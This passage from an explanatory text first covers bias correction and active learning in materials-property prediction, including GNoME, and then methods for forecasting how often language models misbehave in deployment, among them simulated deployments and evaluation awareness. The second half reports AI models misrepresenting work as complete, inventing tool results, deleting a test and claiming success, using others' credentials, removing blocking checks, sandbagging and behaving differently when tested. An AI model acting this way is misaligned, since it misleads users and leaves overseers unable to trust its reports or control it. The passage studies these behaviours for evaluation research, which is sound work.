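Liu and Kashima compared an ordinary graph neural network with two corrected versions. **Inverse-propensity weighting** trains the network on examples weighted using a domain classifier. **Counterfactual regression** trains one network to predict the property from an internal representation in which training and test molecules look alike, and learns weights at the same time. Both methods used the structures of the test molecules but not their property values.

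| Properties | Inverse-propensity weighting | Counterfactual regression |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisability and zero-point vibrational energy | Improved under every bias | Improved more |
| Internal energy (at two temperatures), enthalpy and free energy | Improved under every bias | No significant change |
| Dipole moment | Improved | Improved more |
| Energies of the two orbitals, and the gap between them | No reliable gain, and sometimes significantly worse | Improved |
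| The properties in ZINC, ESOL and FreeSolv | No reliable gain, and sometimes significantly worse | Improved |

The gains came mostly from molecules that the biased sampling had made rare. For example, when the training set favoured small molecules, both methods improved dipole moment predictions for molecules with 15 or more atoms.

Counterfactual regression did better overall, but not on the four energies, so a developer should test both methods on the property of interest. Weighting helped more when the bias involved atoms or bonds. Liu and Kashima suggest this was because the domain classifier was more accurate for those biases (81% and 87%, against 76% and 79% for the others). That explanation is uncertain, because a more accurate classifier can also mean the two populations are further apart, which leaves more error to correct.

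### Choosing new cases by entropy

Labeling new compounds can add kinds that are missing from the training data, which reweighting can't do. In the earlier test on new alloys, adding just under 1% of them to the training data cut a random forest's error by about two thirds. Developers who don't yet know where their model fails need another way to choose which compounds to label.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ET-AL*, look for families of crystals with too narrow a range of recorded outcomes. They group crystals into the seven crystal systems, which are broad classes of symmetry such as cubic and monoclinic, and measure the diversity of formation energies in each by its entropy,

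h(Y) = −∫ f(y) log f(y) dy,

where f is the density of the energies. If the energies in one system are spread evenly over 4 electronvolts per atom, its entropy is log 4 = 1.39. If those in another are spread evenly over 1, its entropy is 0. The number of crystals does not enter the formula directly, so a system with many nearly identical energies still scores low.

Their method, entropy-targeted active learning, repeats these steps:

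1. Pick the crystal system with the lowest entropy, skipping any that the last five additions failed to improve.
2. Use a Gaussian process, a model that gives a range of plausible values with each prediction, to predict the energy of every unlabelled crystal in that system.
3. Draw 1,000 plausible energies for each crystal and calculate what the system's entropy would become with each one.
4. Label the crystal with the largest expected improvement.

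In their experiment it stopped when the system chosen for improvement already had the highest entropy.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,898 materials from JARVIS, a database of calculated properties. They began with 1,000 labelled materials that excluded every tetragonal and trigonal crystal with a positive formation energy and every orthorhombic one with a negative formation energy. They enlarged this set to 1,954 materials in two ways, with their method and at random. Four kinds of model predicted stiffness (bulk and shear modulus) more accurately on 5,000 test materials after training on the entropy-selected set than on the random one. The largest improvements were mostly for materials unlike the original 1,000.

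This result is encouraging because the method chose materials by formation energy, and the models predicted something else. But the researchers had created the kind of gap that entropy detects. They trained each model 30 times with different random settings but always on the same two training sets, so the results don't show how much a different random selection would have changed the comparison. Some families may also have low entropy because their energies naturally span a narrow range.

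### GNoME and the meaning of a hit

The best-known project to enlarge its own training data is GNoME (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). The researchers started with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project. In each round, they generated candidates by altering known crystals, used graph neural networks to pick the promising ones, and calculated their energies with DFT. They used the results as training data for the next round and the new crystals as starting points for further candidates.

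Over six rounds, the hit rate rose from under 6% to over 80% for models that used the crystal structure. For models that used only the chemical formula, it rose from under 3% to 33%, with 100 random structures tried for each formula. The candidates changed along with the training data, so the rise does not measure the effect of more data alone. The hit rate is a precision, so it does not measure recall.

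A hit here is a crystal whose energy, calculated with DFT, is below the hull of the Materials Project. GNoME produced 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier databases, but only 381,000 new ones remained on the hull after they were also compared with one another. To check the labels, Merchant and colleagues recalculated some energies with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals still counted as stable.

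Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, argued that a new material should also be novel, possible to make and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three. They drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's public list of stable structures and matched every one to a known structure in the ICSD, usually one with higher symmetry. If their matches are sound, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the list has such a counterpart.

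They also found that the four most common symmetry groups in the list, which cover about 34% of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common groups in the ICSD lacks one, and it covers 1% of structures. They attribute the difference mainly to calculations that impose order on atoms that would be disordered in a real crystal. About 11% of the entries contain one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium or plutonium, which limits their usefulness.

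A compound can match a known structure without anyone having made it. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 publicly released GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas added to the ICSD since 1980. Only 3.6% had the same set of elements as any of those formulas, but 76.8% had a familiar pattern of proportions. At least in this sample, GNoME's novelty is mostly in its combinations of elements. GNoME's developers chose the 5,000 by a rule they did not fully describe, so the figures may not hold for the full list. Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500 new structural prototypes, but some may be ordered versions of known disordered crystals.

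Experimenters have independently made crystals that match 736 of the predictions, which is the strongest evidence that some of the predictions are real. Nobody can turn this count into a success rate without a record of failed attempts. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) report both successes and failures in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*. They scored unmade compounds from GNoME, the Materials Project and Alexandria by how likely chemists were to be able to make them, then attempted 16 and succeeded with 7. With so few attempts, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%, and it applies only to compounds chosen in this way. The 80% hit rate is good evidence that the networks learned to predict DFT, but it does not estimate the share of compounds that a laboratory could make.

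### More records or more materials

Researchers can also enlarge a database by adding measurements of materials it already contains. In *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, Datta (2026) used a language model to collect data from published papers on electro-optic crystals, whose refractive index changes in an electric field. At four stages of the work, Datta left out each material with enough data in turn and checked whether a model trained on the others predicted it better than their average value did.

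| Snapshot | Records | Materials | Materials predicted better than by the average | Cross-validated error (log₁₀ units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 367 | 10 | 1 of 4 | 0.600 |
| Merged | 517 | 15 | 6 of 8 | 0.450 |
| Rebuilt | 400 | 19 | 8 of 10 | 0.337 |
| Current | 448 | 22 | 9 of 13 | 0.348 |

Datta concludes that success on unseen materials was more closely related to the number of distinct materials than to the number of records. The clearest evidence is the step from the merged to the rebuilt snapshot, when the database lost 117 records but gained four materials, and the model improved. But some increase in the number of successes was to be expected because he tested more materials each time, and the success rate fell from 80% to 69% in the last step.

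He cautions that the snapshots are not a controlled comparison, because the papers, the list of recognised materials and the rules for accepting a value all changed between them. The data are also noisy. In a check against 303 values read by hand, only 51% of the values his system extracted were right in every field, and several held-out materials had only three to five records.

Datta proposes a controlled test that draws different numbers of materials from one fixed database. Before paying for new labels, a laboratory could, for example, train one model on 20 records from each of 10 materials and another on 10 records from each of 20 materials, then test both on materials absent from both training sets.

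## Estimating how language models behave in use

Developers of large language models seldom publish a full list of the text they trained on. An evaluator can still estimate how often a finished model misbehaves in use, because that estimate, like the one for a finished screener, does not require knowing the training data. (They do matter if the model has already seen the test questions, so it is safer to use questions written after the developer collected its training data.)

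For a stability screener, y was a fact about a compound, but a language model writes something new each time, so y needs a new definition. Let x be the whole conversation up to the model's reply, and let y be 1 if a grader judges that the reply contains misbehaviour and 0 if not. The grader is often another language model with written instructions. The rate of misbehaviour in use is the average of y over people's real conversations with the model.

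### Matching test prompts to usage

Take an invented assistant whose developer tests it on 900 single questions and 100 long sessions with software tools. It falsely claims to have finished the work in 0.5% of the questions and 8% of the sessions, which gives a failure rate of 1.25% on the test. If long sessions make up 40% of real use, the expected rate in use is

0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 8% = 3.5%.

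This is ordinary importance weighting, with a weight of 0.67 for each question and 4 for each session. Eight failed sessions account for 3.2 of the 3.5 points, so the standard error is about 1.1 points. The calculation also assumes that the long sessions in the test are like the long sessions in use. OpenAI states in an account of its safeguards for long-running models that an evaluation should reflect the distribution and length of real sessions.

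Conversations differ in so many ways that no short list of groups will describe them well. A developer with access to its own traffic can avoid needing such a list by drawing test prompts at random from that traffic.

Many safety tests instead use prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set contains real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, so the prompts are selected on an outcome, but that of an older model rather than the one being tested. GPT-5.1 gave an unsafe reply to 29.4% of the harassment prompts in the set, but its rate of harassment in use was 70 per 100,000 replies, about 400 times lower.

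Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to convert such scores into rates. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used data from only three earlier models to fit a straight line between the logarithm of the test score and the logarithm of the rate in use. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line for that category gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the rate after release was 11.4 per 100,000.

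### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, propose using the previous model's conversations to test the next model. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply to each prefix, in software as close as possible to the real service.
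3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the instructions to the graders, then count how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The average in step 4 is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under the old model's distribution of prefixes. No weights are necessary if the next model's users have similar conversations. The method covers only one reply at a time, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

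The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims of finished work. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, Enterprise accounts, other companies' software and the coding tool Codex, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining conversations.

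Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but doesn't test the graders. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add about 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the observed rate. The forecast would look accurate, but for a behaviour as rare as extremist content (4.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4), most of the reported cases would be false. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

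### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest test of a method is whether it predicts if a behaviour will become more or less common with the new model. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 behaviours, giving 27 comparisons over three changes of model. In 13 of these, the rate in use changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked behaviours, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

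The contrast is partly due to extremist content. No model failed any of the Challenging Prompts on that subject, and the researchers counted the three resulting ties as wrong predictions. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

Before release, a developer does not know which rates will change 1.5-fold and has to go by the size of the predicted change. In the published figures, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the direction was right in 10 of those 12. That is still a good record, though the number of cases is small.

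Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

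Simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). It did better on the behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, where it was closer for 8 of 11. The table gives six examples, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
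| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts as true after reasoning that they are not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on invented tool results, in the first row, where the previous rate would have led OpenAI to expect about a third of the number that occurred. It did worst on calculator hacking, in the last row, which was 21 times as common as forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The scoring rule measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts, so common behaviours have the most influence. The large gain in the first row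 roughly cancelled the large loss on facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the simulation's remaining deficit.

The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also weakens the evidence somewhat. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the results. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely in advance, were not significantly better than either baseline. The April forecasts appeared to beat the previous rates on average, until the researchers found that they had copied one of those rates as 74 instead of 267.7. The final advantage over Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) also reflects corrections they made after seeing the results, and they say it should not count as confirmation.

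### Old conversations and artificial software

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model or because the simulation does not behave like the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by having GPT-5.4 also answer prefixes from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its simulated rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in use. Then

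r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ].

The first factor on the right is the prefix error. Its two rates use the same model and software and differ only in the mix of conversations, as in a covariate shift. The second factor is the environment error, where the conversations come from the same deployment but the model replies differently in the simulation. This is a conditional shift, which reweighting the prefixes can't remove. The two errors can also cancel. If old prefixes made a behaviour look twice as common and the software made it look half as common, the forecast would be right by chance.

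The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind the real service.

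Prefix error was smaller but may be easy to reduce. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, which suggests sampling only the latest weeks instead of the longer periods the researchers used. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during the weeks they studied, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

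Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, are harder to simulate. An agent might read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

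They tested this on sessions drawn from about 120,000 in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and had it pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. The judge is a domain classifier, and with all the aids in place it did little better than guessing, although a stronger judge might still find a difference. The simulator and the judge were also based on the same model, and the researchers had revised the instructions to both over eight rounds.

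### Using public conversations

Only the developer has the private logs. To find out how well an outsider could forecast without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers had offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. Three GPT-5-series models each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

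Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in half. So an outside evaluator can use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but should be cautious about using it to choose between two similar models. Part of the error is probably due to chance. A behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 should occur about five times in a sample of this size, but a count anywhere from one to ten would not be surprising.

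Outsiders usually also can't see a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its reply. Some behaviours are hard to recognise without it, such as making a claim after reasoning that it is false. When the graders could not read the reasoning, the average error for these behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these checks used ChatGPT, and the old conversations in WildChat also came from ChatGPT, so WildChat may be less useful for another company's models. It is also not designed for testing agents.

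For agents already in use, an outsider can grade recorded sessions directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set. With this many sessions, the sampling error is only about 0.15 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is which users the figures represent, because the sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, which published the study.

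### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. If the simulation finds none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 failures per million conversations, or 300 a day.

The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection threshold. The researchers found no new kind in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies, and they calculated that they would have noticed any that occurred at a rate above about 3 per 100,000. That calculation assumes that the automated search never misses a kind that occurs ten or more times. The evidence for this assumption is one retrospective case, in which the search would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

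Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which could help when the evaluator can tell which conversations are risky. It can't help with failures that depend on a new ability, such as controlling a tool that no earlier model had, because the model has no chance to use that ability in old conversations.

In a December 2026 account of its methods, OpenAI describes another way to look for rare failures. "Auditor" agents use a large computing budget to alter a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. These findings are good evidence that a failure is possible, but not of how often it happens. The auditors choose each new scenario based on the result of the last one, and nobody knows how common any of the scenarios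 is in real use, so the findings can't be weighted to estimate a rate.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Even a test with the right mix of tasks can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. For example, a coding agent might heed a warning not to change a database in 60% of tests but 85% of real sessions with the same task.

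The type of shift depends on what counts as the input x. If x is only the task, the difference is a conditional shift. If x is everything the model can see, it includes signs of a test, such as an implausible file or an oddly convenient obstacle. Then there may be no shift in p(y | x), but the overlap condition fails because the test sample has no cases without those signs. Adding more database tasks to the test, or giving them more weight, does not change the 60% or supply cases without those signs.

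Language models were already good at spotting tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an experiment from that year with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For transcripts of agents, it scored 0.95.

Williams and colleagues ran a similar check with GPT-5.2 as the detector. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file named solution.py. On equal numbers of tests and real conversations, it would be right about 97% of the time. The limit D'Amour and colleagues proved implies that some importance weights would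 then have to be about 30 or more, or 1/30 or less. The detector also saw the model's replies, so the prompts alone may be harder to tell apart.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested during the task. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the work when that is not part of the scenario. Williams and colleagues found metagaming in 62% to 76% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The rate was 0.12% in real conversations.

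Simulated deployments were much closer to real use. On each of three measures of awareness, their rate was within a factor of 2.6 of that in real conversations. This was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was answering prefixes from its own deployment.

Rates of test awareness based on what a model writes can also be too low. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveys models whose parameters are public and finds that most hardly ever mention a test, even in scenarios built to provoke misconduct. It warns that a model can act on such awareness without expressing it, in which case monitoring the output will miss it. It also finds that the plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the surrounding scenario, which is useful for test designers.

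### Worse in the test than in use

The usual fear is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, so a test would understate the rate of misbehaviour in use. Hobbhahn (2025) gave evidence for this in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research. He reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that inducing this awareness made such behaviour less common.

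By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The models were acting as agents on long tasks in which they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

Infobae's news report on the research, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), gives results for a test of whether agents respect warnings and for real cases from anonymised Codex records. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, depending on the model. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

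The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Of all test attempts, 46.1% succeeded. Among attempts where the model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, 61.3% succeeded. Among those where it inferred that it should resist prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads), only 22.8% did. The mistake is understandable because a warning in a file looks much like a planted instruction, which a model should ignore.

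These percentages alone could be misleading, since some test cases with a less obvious purpose may also be harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the model about the test. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Success rose substantially when they named the correct objective and fell substantially when they named an incorrect one. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it shows that the model's belief about the objective can change its behaviour.

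It does not show that such beliefs account for the whole gap. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the correct objective, overall success would have risen by about 15 points, which is more than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. The models with the largest gaps also named a wrong objective most often, so they might have gained more than the average.

The rest of the gap could come from the comparison itself, because the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately. The real warnings may have been clearer or easier to obey, in which case part of the gap would come from the mix of cases rather than from awareness. Closer matching could reduce that part, and so could weighting the cases if the records describe the relevant differences. Six models from one company are also too few to say how other models would behave.

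A separate experiment with another company's model supports the same conclusion about objectives. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested by whether they describe the request as a test of the model's abilities or of its limits. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a test of its abilities. An evaluator who records only whether a model mentioned being tested would combine two groups of responses with very different compliance rates.

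The finding that merely announcing a test has no effect may not hold for every model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offers an easy way to cheat, with and without an added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the drop could be another effect of the objective.

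### Making tests more realistic and measuring the gap

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests more like deployment, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. The second is a case where the training data do affect the quality of a test. Suppression usually means altering the model's internal activity while it runs. This is risky because the evaluator is then testing a slightly different model from the one people use.

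In its December account, OpenAI warns that a model can recognize a simulated deployment even when the task comes from real use, because the invented tool responses may contradict one another. A setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The 49.5% that Williams and colleagues achieved against a judge based on GPT-5.4 will therefore need rechecking with newer judges, and developers will need to keep comparing forecasts with what happens after release.

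Anthropic has similar doubts about its own tests. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also raises the possibility of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic has begun to base some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and acknowledges that its ways of measuring models' awareness of being tested are imperfect.

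A realistic test can still represent the wrong population. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security systems in a convincing test, but whose developers intend to use it in a different cybersecurity role. Even if the model believes the test is real, the result will provide little evidence of how it would behave in that other role.

Correcting a test result also requires an estimate of how noticing the test changed the model's choices, not just how often the model noticed. In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model scored evidence from the model's internal activity and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the report for offering little or no estimate of how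 those choices changed.

Bounds like those used earlier for untested nitrides show how uncertain this makes the rate of misbehaviour. Suppose (these figures are invented) that an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of its transcripts, none of them among the 43%. If nobody knows what the model would have done in the 43% had it not noticed the test, its true rate of misbehaviour across the audit's scenarios could be anywhere from 2% to 45%.

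OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. The tests were still useful for ranking its models, since models that scored better also tended to do better in real use. Using past gaps to correct a new model's score is much less reliable. If a new model heeded warnings in 50% of test cases, and its gap fell within the range that Hsu and Arnesen found, it would heed them in 60% to 87% of real cases.
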